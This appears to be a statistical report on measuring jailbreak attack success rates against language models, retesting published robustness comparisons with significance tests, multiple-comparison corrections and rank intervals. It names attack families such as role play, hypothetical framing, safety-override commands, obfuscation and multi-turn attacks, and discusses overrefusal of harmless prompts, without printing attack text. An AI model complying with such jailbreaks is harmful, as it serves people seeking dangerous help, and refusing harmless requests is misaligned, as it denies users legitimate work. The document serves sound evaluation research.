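False positives accumulate when an attack gets many attempts, because a prompt counts as a success if the judge records even one. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has an FPR of 1%. The chance of at least one false success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With an FPR of 0.1%, it is about 10%. Two models that the attack never breaks could therefore have measured ASR@100s of 63% and 10% if the judge's FPR differed this much between them. A check of 100 responses could not detect this difference, because even with no false positives Wilson's upper limit on the FPR is 3.7%.

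These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge always misjudged the same 1% of prompts and never the others, the measured ASR@100 would stay at 1%. Real judges probably fall between these extremes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this problem in best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. Best-of-N had the highest measured ASR of the attacks compared against Gemma 3 1B, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. This adjustment is too severe when the judge flags several responses to the same prompt, since the attacker needs only one real success. With a precision of 22% and ten independent flags, the chance that at least one is real is 92%.

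*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. People can then read the flagged responses to each prompt until they find a real success or run out. This removes the false positives, except any that the readers miss. False negatives remain, but they matter less than with a single attempt, because an attack that works repeatedly on a prompt gives the judge several chances to flag a success.

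## Comparing several models at once

A table of seven models contains 21 pairs, and a reader looking for the most robust model in effect compares them all. If the seven were equally robust, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. The chance of at least one would be about 44%, lower than the 66% for independent tests, because pairs that share a model tend to produce false positives together.

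*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, by Niloy and Rahaman, is a comparison of this kind. They gave seven open models the same 250 prompts, 50 from each of five attack families, and took one response per prompt. The families were direct requests, role play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the safety instructions, and obfuscation, which encodes or disguises the request. A language model judged the responses. The table gives the ASRs in percent:

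| Model | Direct | Role play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 | 29.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 | 26.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 | 17.2 |

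Niloy and Rahaman used unpaired tests and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs. They did not correct for the number of tests because, they said, the study was exploratory.

### Three corrections and the questions they answer

A reader who chose one pair of models before seeing the data can use an uncorrected p-value, but a reader who looks through the whole table needs a correction for multiple comparisons. The right correction depends on which errors matter.

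The **Bonferroni correction** limits the chance of finding even one false difference in the table to 5%. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 21 pairs a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0024.

**Holm** gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on.
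3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the pairs before it are significant.

**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false differences among those reported. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/21, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and reports a difference for that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of dependence, and pairwise comparisons do not always meet this condition. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for differences worth following up, while Holm is better for a table whose entries people will quote individually.

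The next table was calculated for this report from the published totals and does not appear in the paper. The six comparisons between Mistral and the other models have p-values far below every limit, so the table starts with the seventh comparison.

| Order | Pair | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Llama-3.2, Llama-3 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.017 |
| 8 | Llama-3.2, Llama-3.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0036 | 0.019 |
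| 9 | Qwen2.5, Llama-3 | 0.0015 | 0.0038 | 0.021 |
| 10 | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 0.024 |
| 11 | Llama-3.2, Phi-4 | 0.0055 | 0.0045 | 0.026 |
| 12 | Gemma2, Llama-3 | 0.017 | 0.0050 | 0.029 |
| 13 | Qwen2.5, Phi-4 | 0.017 | 0.0056 | 0.031 |
| 14 | Gemma2, Llama-3.1 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.033 |

Holm stops at the tenth pair and leaves nine differences, the same nine as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves 13.

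Nine is a cautious count, because the totals only allow unpaired tests. If the outcomes of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, as in Wang's rule of thumb, all 14 original differences would be significant in paired tests with Holm's correction. Niloy and Rahaman offer the responses and verdicts on request, which would make it possible to run the paired tests.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they leave out of the paper. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied the Holm correction to all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU, although only the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were of interest. Even with 14,042 questions in the test, three of the eight gaps were not significant after the correction, whereas all eight would have been significant without it.

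Correcting for multiple comparisons can leave most of a ranking intact. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting tasks, 34 of 36 differences between models remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, with only about 160 tasks. The other two were between models next to each other in the ranking. The choice of correction matters more when the evidence is weak. *ProactBench* (2026) reports correlations between tests both with and without correction. For one part of the benchmark, three of six correlations remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg and none did under Holm.

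### Why the top model looks better than it is

These corrections apply to differences between models and don't change the ASRs. The lowest measured ASR in a table usually underestimates that model's true ASR, because a model ranks first partly through robustness and partly through luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it.

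*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for bidders who value the same item with independent errors. The winning bid is too high on average by the standard error of one bid times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two bidders and 1.35 for seven. The same formula applies to the measured ASRs of equally robust models. If seven models all had a true ASR of 20% and faced separate samples of 250 prompts, the lowest measured ASR would average about 16.6% and the highest about 23.4%. Using the same prompts for every model reduces the bias, because an unusually easy set raises all the rates. If the measured rates had a correlation of one half, the lowest would be 2.4 points too low on average instead of 3.4.

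In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 14 tests of ability. They ranked the models on a random half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, 200 times per test. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average across the tests. The bias would be smaller on a full test, since halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

Their correction draws a random sample of somewhat fewer tasks than the test contains, ranks the models again, and records how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full test. It averages this excess over thousands of draws, scales the average down to match the full number of tasks, and subtracts the result from the top model's score on the full test. In the split-half check, this reduced the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

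On the full tests, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The correction was 3.07 points on Tau2 Airline, which had seven models and 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, it was 0.90 points, and seven of the 13 records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Xu and colleagues warn that the method may overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the sampling noise. The method also doesn't account for variation from new responses or from the judge.

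A simpler remedy is to choose the most robust model on half of the prompts and report its ASR on the other half. This removes the selection bias but uses only half the data for each step, so a fresh set of prompts is better if the laboratory can obtain one.

### Intervals for a model's rank

A rank interval gives the positions that a model could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build it from corrected pairwise tests. With the most robust model in first place, the interval for one of M models runs

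- from 1 + the number of models that are significantly more robust
- to M − the number of models that are significantly less robust.

Llama-3-8B has the lowest ASR of the seven models, and three models are significantly less robust than it under the Holm correction, so its rank interval is 1 to 4. No model is significantly more robust than Phi-4 and only Mistral is significantly less robust, so Phi-4's rank interval is 1 to 6.

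If the correction covers all 21 pairs, the intervals are simultaneous, meaning all seven contain the true ranks in at least 95% of repeated studies. They remain valid for a reader who picks a model after seeing the table. Correcting only for the comparisons that involve one model can give narrower intervals, but these are valid only if that model was chosen in advance.

The bootstrap is a common alternative, but it can fail when models are tied. In simulations with ties in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm. Xu and colleagues also compute rank intervals by resampling, but they draw smaller samples, partly to deal with ties. Their default 80% intervals put 13 of 173 entries in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, while 95% intervals put 24 in it.

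Rank intervals also depend on what the analyst treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, they could tell all the models apart. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger population, the average scores stayed the same, but many intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

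### When the attack families are a sample

The same choice arises with Niloy and Rahaman's five attack families. Llama-3.2-3B had 77 successes in 250 and Llama-3-8B had 43, a difference of 13.6 points. Treating the prompts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0004.

However, 32 of the 34 extra successes come from hypothetical framing. The differences by family are 4, 0, 64, 4 and −4 percentage points. Without hypothetical framing, the models have 36 and 34 successes in 200.

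The t-test on category averages from the ten-category example also works for attack families. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistical practice, describes it as a test for a small number of large clusters. The five differences average 13.6 points with a standard error of 12.7, so t is about 1.1 and the p-value is about 0.34. The 95% interval runs from −22 to 49 points. The test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which is doubtful here because one is 64 points and the rest are near zero. The sign-flipping permutation test gives a p-value of 0.5, but with five families it cannot give one below 0.0625.

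The two analyses support different claims:

- The p-value of 0.0004 supports the claim that Llama-3-8B would have a lower ASR on new prompts from these five families, in equal numbers and scored by the same judge. This difference also survives Holm.
- The p-value of 0.34 means that the study does not establish that Llama-3-8B is more robust to jailbreaks in general. It does not show that the models are equally robust either, since the interval allows a large difference in either direction.

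There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that hypothetical framing succeeds more often against Llama-3.2-3B than against Llama-3-8B. It succeeded on 41 of 50 prompts against Llama-3.2-3B and 9 of 50 against Llama-3-8B, a difference large enough to survive a Bonferroni correction for all 105 combinations of a model pair and an attack family.

Even Mistral's much higher ASR is hard to generalize from only five families. Mistral had the highest rate in every family, and t-tests on the family differences give p-values between 0.003 and 0.03 against the other six models. None of these differences remains significant after a Holm correction for all 21 pairwise comparisons.

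A common method in machine learning compares average ranks over several datasets instead. Two systems count as different if their average ranks differ by more than a threshold called the critical difference. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), this threshold was 3.68 positions for seven systems and six datasets. With five attack families it would be about 4.0, and only Mistral's differences from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B exceed it.

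Both methods are approximate because the researchers chose the families instead of drawing them at random. Direct requests are unmodified and involve no attack, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that including such requests changes what an average over attack methods measures. Without the direct requests, the two Llama models' ASRs rise to 37.5% and 21.5%.

### A 24-point difference that disappeared

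Niloy and Rahaman also scored the responses with a rule-based judge, which counted a response as a success unless it contained a stock refusal phrase or was very short. Under this judge, the ASR was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. An unpaired test would give a p-value below one in ten million, which would remain significant after any of the corrections. Under the language-model judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4% respectively, with a p-value of 0.73.

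The rules detected refusals written with straight apostrophes but missed those with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 recorded successes were missed refusals, and removing them lowers its ASR to 21.2%. The rules also counted many confused attempts to decode obfuscated requests as successes. Niloy and Rahaman attribute the difference to the judge and make no claim about the two models' training.

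Niloy and Rahaman also had not validated the language-model judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge received only the first 500 characters of each response. It was a version of Phi-4, so Phi-4's ASR depends on the model's ratings of its own responses.

In the overall rates, a response is a success if the judge labeled it "harmful" or "partial". Niloy and Rahaman chose this rule after seeing the judge's results. If only "harmful" counts, Llama-3.2-3B has three successes and Llama-3-8B has four, so the 13.6-point difference between them comes entirely from responses labeled "partial". Mistral still has the most successes, with 22.

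### A table that shows which differences are supported

As Wang notes, one error bar per model cannot settle every comparison, so a table of several models needs a column for the differences themselves. The layout below uses the study's totals, with Wilson intervals for the ASRs and unpaired tests with Holm's correction for the last two columns:

| Model | Successes in 250 | ASR (95% interval) | Range over families | Rank interval | Significantly lower ASR than |
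|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 | 17.2% (13.0 to 22.4) | 0 to 64% | 1 to 4 | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2, Mistral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 18.4% (14.1 to 23.7) | 0 to 60% | 1 to 5 | Llama-3.2, Mistral |
| Phi-4-14B | 50 | 20.0% (15.5 to 25.4) | 0 to 62% | 1 to 6 | Mistral |
| Gemma2-9B | 65 | 26.0% (21.0 to 31.8) | 0 to 56% | 1 to 6 | Mistral |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 29.2% (23.9 to 35.1) | 4 to 66% | 2 to 6 | Mistral |
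| Llama-3.2-3B | 77 | 30.8% (25.4 to 36.8) | 2 to 82% | 3 to 6 | Mistral |
| Mistral-7B | 155 | 62.0% (55.8 to 67.8) | 36 to 94% | 7 | None |

A pair of models missing from the last column is unresolved. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this term for models whose order cannot be determined from the data.

A note under the table should give the judge and its criterion for success, the number of attempts, the test, the correction, the number of comparisons and the population the intervals describe. The intervals in this table apply to new prompts from the same five families. If the families were treated as a sample of possible attacks, t-tests with Holm's correction would find no significant differences, and every model's rank interval would be 1 to 7.

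## How published robustness claims hold up

Anyone who knows two models' attack success rates and the number of prompts can retest the comparison in a few minutes. The first four steps below use only published numbers, while the last three usually require details of how the researchers ran the study.

1. Multiply each rate by the number of prompts to recover the counts. The result should be close to a whole number. A rate of 1.2% can't come from one result on each of 100 prompts, for example, so it must be based on a different number of results.
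2. Check that both rates measure the same thing, with the same prompts, number of attempts, judge and criterion for success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the code they release, so a reader may have to ask the researchers.
3. Compute the unpaired p-value, then the exact McNemar p-value for the largest and smallest overlap that the totals allow. With x successes against one model and a smaller number, y, against the other, at most y prompts can be shared. At least x + y − n must be shared, or none if that number is negative.
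4. If the prompts come in groups, work out how strong the correlation within groups would have to be to overturn the result. For groups of m prompts, the tipping point for the intraclass correlation of the differences is r = ((gap / (t × standard error))² − 1) / (m − 1). Here t is the cutoff for the number of groups, which is 2.57 for six groups and 2.13 for sixteen.
5. Find out whether the responses or the attack involved chance, and whether the researchers repeated the run.
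6. Find out whether people checked the judge's verdicts for each model, and compare the judge's error rate with the ASRs.
7. Count the comparisons in the study and correct for them, unless there was a reason to pick this pair before seeing the data.

If the result in step 3 is significant at both ends of the range, the overlap doesn't matter. If it is significant at only one end, the claim is unresolved until someone publishes the discordant counts.

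### The claim that o1 improved on two measures at once

In 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reasoning models such as o1 were a "Pareto improvement" on existing models, meaning they complied less often with harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked the claim for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public prompt sets in the OpenAI paper. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests, and XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to stab a balloon.

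The paper showed these results in a figure, so Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels. o1 correctly handled 274 of the harmful requests and 232 of the harmless prompts, while Claude correctly handled 247 and 222. The table gives the errors, Beyer and colleagues' unpaired p-values, and the range of p-values that a paired test could give. The counts in the second row are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

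| Set and judge | Errors, o1 and Claude | Unpaired p | Paired p, largest to smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 39 and 66 of 313 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | about 25 and 31 of 313 | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
| XSTest | 18 and 28 of 250 | 0.12 | 0.002 to 0.18 |

A Pareto claim requires both differences to be real, so both p-values must be below 0.05. The two tests need no correction, because if one difference is absent, the test of that difference already limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. The public data did not meet this standard because of the result on XSTest.

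However, the tests treated the two models' results as separate samples. If at least 13 of the 18 harmless prompts that o1 refused were also among the 28 that Claude refused, the difference would be significant under the exact McNemar test. The threshold for the mid-p version is 11. We would expect about two shared errors if the models' errors were unrelated, and about 12 if their correlation were one half, as in Wang's rule of thumb. The overrefusal result is therefore borderline, and OpenAI could settle it by publishing the number of shared errors.

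The difference on harmful requests is statistically significant however much the successful requests against the two models overlap, but it depends on the judge. According to the human labels in Guan and colleagues' appendix, o1 responded safely to 92% of the requests and Claude to 90%. Compared with those labels, the automated judge understated Claude's robustness by 11.1 percentage points and o1's by only 4.5. With the human labels, a paired exact test could find a significant difference only if practically every request that succeeded against o1 also succeeded against Claude.

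The result on harmful requests also doesn't extend to other kinds of harm. If StrongREJECT's six categories are a sample from a longer list, an intraclass correlation of 0.03 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant, or 0.005 if the two models' outcomes were unrelated. Even the lowest value implied by Miller's ability tests was 0.09.

Beyer and colleagues stress that the paper's findings as a whole "remain sound and well-supported", but only because it also reports results on larger internal datasets. This view is reasonable, although nobody outside OpenAI can run the same checks on the internal data. OpenAI has since made a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra, describing it as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming. That claim also needs evidence of both differences.

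### Retesting a table with 50 prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. Their table shows how large a difference in attack success rate has to be to be distinguishable from chance with 50 prompts.

One of the attacks searches for text to append to the request. According to the language-model judge, it succeeded on 9 prompts against Llama 2 and 17 against Vicuna. An unpaired test of this 16-point difference gives a p-value of 0.07. A paired test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.008 to 0.17, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether the difference is significant.

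Eight attacks and three pairs of models make 24 comparisons. With this judge, ten of them show a significant difference in unpaired tests, and nine remain significant after a Holm correction. Eight of the nine involve Vicuna, which was much more vulnerable than the other two models to several attacks. After the correction, the smallest significant difference was 26 points and the largest nonsignificant one was 20.

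Of the 15 unresolved comparisons, eight could not reach significance in an exact McNemar test even with the most favorable overlap. In the other seven, significance depends on the overlap, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Publishing the discordant counts could resolve up to seven more comparisons without new experiments.

The choice of judge also affects the result. For the same search attack, a classifier trained for the task counted 2 successes against Llama 2 and 18 against Vicuna, while a check for refusal phrases counted 17 and 45. Both differences have p-values below 0.001. Llama 2 was more robust according to all three judges, but the difference ranged from 16 percentage points with the classifier to 56 with the third judge.

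Two details of the set-up affect step 2 of the procedure. In one attack that rewords requests, the model under attack also does the rewording and decides whether its own answer was a refusal. The attack never succeeded against Llama 2 and succeeded on 32 prompts against Vicuna, but this may be because Llama 2 is worse at rewording harmful requests or less willing to do it. Nguyen and colleagues also ran Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.6 and the other two models at 0.8, so any difference between Qwen3 and the others may be partly due to temperature.

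### Retesting three larger tables

Each of the next three studies tested six or more models with at least 100 prompts and published the attack success rates. The studies are not a random sample of the literature, so they cannot show what share of published claims a retest would confirm.

- Chu and colleagues' evaluation is one of the well-cited studies that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. It covers eight models and 160 requests in 16 categories. The retest uses the lowest and highest rates for unmodified requests, which were 31% for Llama 2 7B and 52% for Vicuna 7B.
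- Kumarappan and Mujoo ran 1,000 five-message conversations about illegal activities against seven models. The retest uses the two lowest rates, 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7% for Claude 3 Haiku.
- Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses on six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Without a defense, four models refused every prompt. The retest uses the other two, Phi-4 14B at 24% and Granite 4.1 30B at 56%.

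| Models | Successes | Unpaired p | Paired p, largest to smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B | about 50 and 83 of 160 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 to 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 2 and 17 of 1,000 | 0.0005 | below 0.0001 to 0.0007 |
| Phi-4, Granite 4.1 | 24 and 56 of 100 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 to 0.0005 |

All three differences are significant whatever the overlap. The doubts about them come from the other steps.

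#### Llama 2 and Vicuna

The difference between Llama 2 and Vicuna would also remain statistically significant under a fair amount of clustering, up to an intraclass correlation of about 0.25 if the two models' outcomes are uncorrelated and about 0.6 if their correlation is 0.5.

Some of the prompts are harmless, which weakens the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the "adult content" category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the unmodified requests. Part of the 21-point difference may therefore come from Llama 2 refusing more of the harmless requests. Anyone with the responses could check this by removing the harmless prompts and repeating the test.

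#### Gemini and Claude

The 1,000 conversations fall into 100 categories of ten. The evidence is about as strong as the p-value suggests if the 17 successes against Claude came from 17 different categories, but very weak if they came from only two. The difference stops being statistically significant when the intraclass correlation reaches roughly 0.23.

The judge's labels also differed from human labels in 2% of a validation sample, which is more than either model's measured ASR, though people reviewed the cases marked as uncertain. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash, an earlier model from the developer of one of the two models compared.

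Kumarappan and Mujoo also sent each conversation's final message alone, without the four messages before it. Gemini failed on 13 of the 1,000 messages and Claude on one (p ≤ 0.002), so Claude was significantly more robust in this test, whereas Gemini was significantly more robust to the full conversations. Kumarappan and Mujoo rightly limit their claim about Gemini to multi-turn attacks, since neither model was more robust in both tests.

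#### Phi-4 and the effect of an inactive filter

Pratap and colleagues found a similar reversal. DeepSeek-R1 32B refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks, while Phi-4 complied with 24. When the attack was spread over four messages, it succeeded in 75.7% of 1,000 conversations with DeepSeek and 56.1% with Phi-4. A monitor checked these conversations but missed most of the successful attacks on the six models tested.

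Their results also show, by accident, how much a rate can change between runs. One defense, a filter meant to block prompts with statistically unusual text, flagged nothing in 3,000 records, so it can't have changed any response. Yet Phi-4's ASR was 11% with the filter and 24% without it. Even if the 11% came from only 100 results, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.016. The 13-point drop must come from another difference between the runs, such as newly sampled responses or a change in the set-up.

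One of the paper's main findings concerns SmoothLLM, a defense that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each and takes a majority vote over the responses. Phi-4's ASR rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, and Pratap and colleagues attribute the increase to the defense. The unpaired p-value is 0.03, but this is the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defense, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for 30 comparisons. The 14-point rise is also barely larger than the 13-point change with a filter that did nothing. Several complete runs with and without the defense would show whether the effect is real.

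### What papers and system cards report

Beyer and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that evaluations rarely include uncertainty. They give no count, so this is an informed impression. Guan and colleagues' paper on o1, one of the few exceptions they name, reported uncertainty and still had the problem with the judge.

Some recent papers use the methods described in earlier sections. Kumarappan and Mujoo report Wilson intervals, SudoBench uses the McNemar test, and Chandrahas applies Holm's correction to all pairs of models. A paper that uses one of these methods may not use the others. Pratap and colleagues report Wilson intervals and had three people check some of the judge's verdicts, but they use unpaired tests and do not correct for multiple comparisons. They state both limits, so a reader can make the corrections.

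Other papers summarize a comparison by counting wins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that their defense for AI agents had the lowest ASR in 62 of 79 columns of results and tied for lowest in 14. A count like this gives a win by one case the same weight as a win by fifty.

Timm and colleagues used the attack as the unit of analysis instead of the prompt, which is unusual. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of more than 100 million combinations of known techniques and counted how many were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference with a p-value below 0.0001 however many attacks worked on both models. When experts combined the techniques, 385 of 500 attacks were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, so Grok was again the more vulnerable model.

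The attacks in this study were a random sample from a defined pool, so its intervals describe the success rate for the whole pool. This gives them a clearer meaning than the intervals for most harmful-behavior sets. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts Wilson's upper limit at about 0.4% for each. The experts also found no universal jailbreak for either model, so the study does not establish which is more robust.

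#### System cards

Developers publish a system card or model card with each new model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. The summaries in these cards often compare models in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The summary mentions error bars for one result, a small difference in factual accuracy.

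In its July 2026 card, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as performing "comparably" to Opus 4.8 on tests of its usage policy and related areas. To check this claim of equivalence, a reader would need both an interval for the difference and the margin within which Anthropic considers two models comparable.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 32.5-point gap would be significant with about 30 independent prompts per model, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. It matters more whether testers found the jailbreaks by attacking Sol, which would favor Astra.

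OpenAI seems to have tested for statistical significance in at least one system card. According to AI Productivity, a website that covers AI software, the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports statistically significant improvements on requests about non-violent crime and self-harm. A September 2026 revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a caution about the alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a jailbreak test in which no attack succeeds.

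Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports the results of automated safety tests as percentage-point changes from an earlier model instead of as rates, and it states that the new model outperforms Gemini 3.5 Flash on content safety. Readers need both rates and the number of prompts to test whether such a change is statistically significant. With 1,000 prompts per model, a two-point fall from 51% to 49% has an unpaired p-value of 0.37, while a two-point fall from 4% to 2% has a p-value of 0.009.

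### Are small sets good enough for large effects?

Beyer and colleagues call for larger prompt sets but also give reasons for using small ones. Attacks on language models require a lot of computation. One common search attack, at its standard settings, runs the model 256,000 times per prompt, so many university groups cannot run it on 500 prompts. Small sets also let researchers test new ideas quickly. And 50 prompts can demonstrate a large enough effect, as in a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which attacks tailored to each model reached very high success rates.

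This argument is sound for claims about a single attack. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is 93%, and more prompts would do little to strengthen the conclusion that the model is vulnerable. The argument also holds for some comparisons between models. Several differences in Nguyen and colleagues' table were above 40 points, and 50 prompts were enough to detect those. But a new model may be only five or ten points better than its predecessor, and with 50 prompts even a 20-point difference was not significant after Holm's correction.

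Beyer and colleagues mention choosing the prompts more carefully as another possible solution. Polo and colleagues showed that 100 well-chosen questions could closely predict a model's score on the more than 15,000 questions of the MMLU exam. The same method might let a researcher estimate a model's ASR on all of HarmBench from a fraction of its prompts. This would save computing time, but the estimate could be no more informative than the ASR measured on all 400 prompts. MMLU is large enough that its full score has little sampling error, but HarmBench is not.

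Small subsets can also create more work for researchers overall. Beyer and colleagues point out that when each group selects its own prompts, later researchers have to rerun the earlier attacks and defenses on a common set before they can compare them. A fixed subset that everyone uses would avoid this.

The last argument for tolerating small test sets is that machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved rapidly while researchers criticized the standard metrics for disagreeing with human judgment. A field can progress when many noisy comparisons point in the right direction on average, but someone choosing between two particular models has only one or two comparisons to go on, and each may be wrong.

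### Does validity matter more than sampling error?

Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned about validity, meaning whether the rates measure what the claim is about, than about sampling error. Several of the retests support this priority. The difference between Llama 2 and Vicuna passed every statistical check, but some of the prompts used to measure it were harmless. The reversals for Gemini and DeepSeek were far too large to be sampling error and occurred because robustness to one kind of attack did not carry over to another.

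Sampling error was the main problem in other cases. On XSTest, the difference between o1 and Claude was too small to establish with 250 prompts, and most of the differences in Nguyen and colleagues' table were too small to establish with 50. Sampling error is also the easiest problem to check for, since the check needs only the totals. Checking the judge or the prompts requires reading the responses, which many papers do not publish. It therefore makes sense to check for sampling error first and spend the reading time on the claims that pass.

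More prompts would not have fixed the problem with the judge in the o1 comparison. With ten times as many harmful requests and the same rates, the 8.6-point difference under the automated judge and the two-point difference under human labels would both have been significant. Human labels would still have been needed to find that o1's advantage was about a quarter as large as the judge's verdicts implied.
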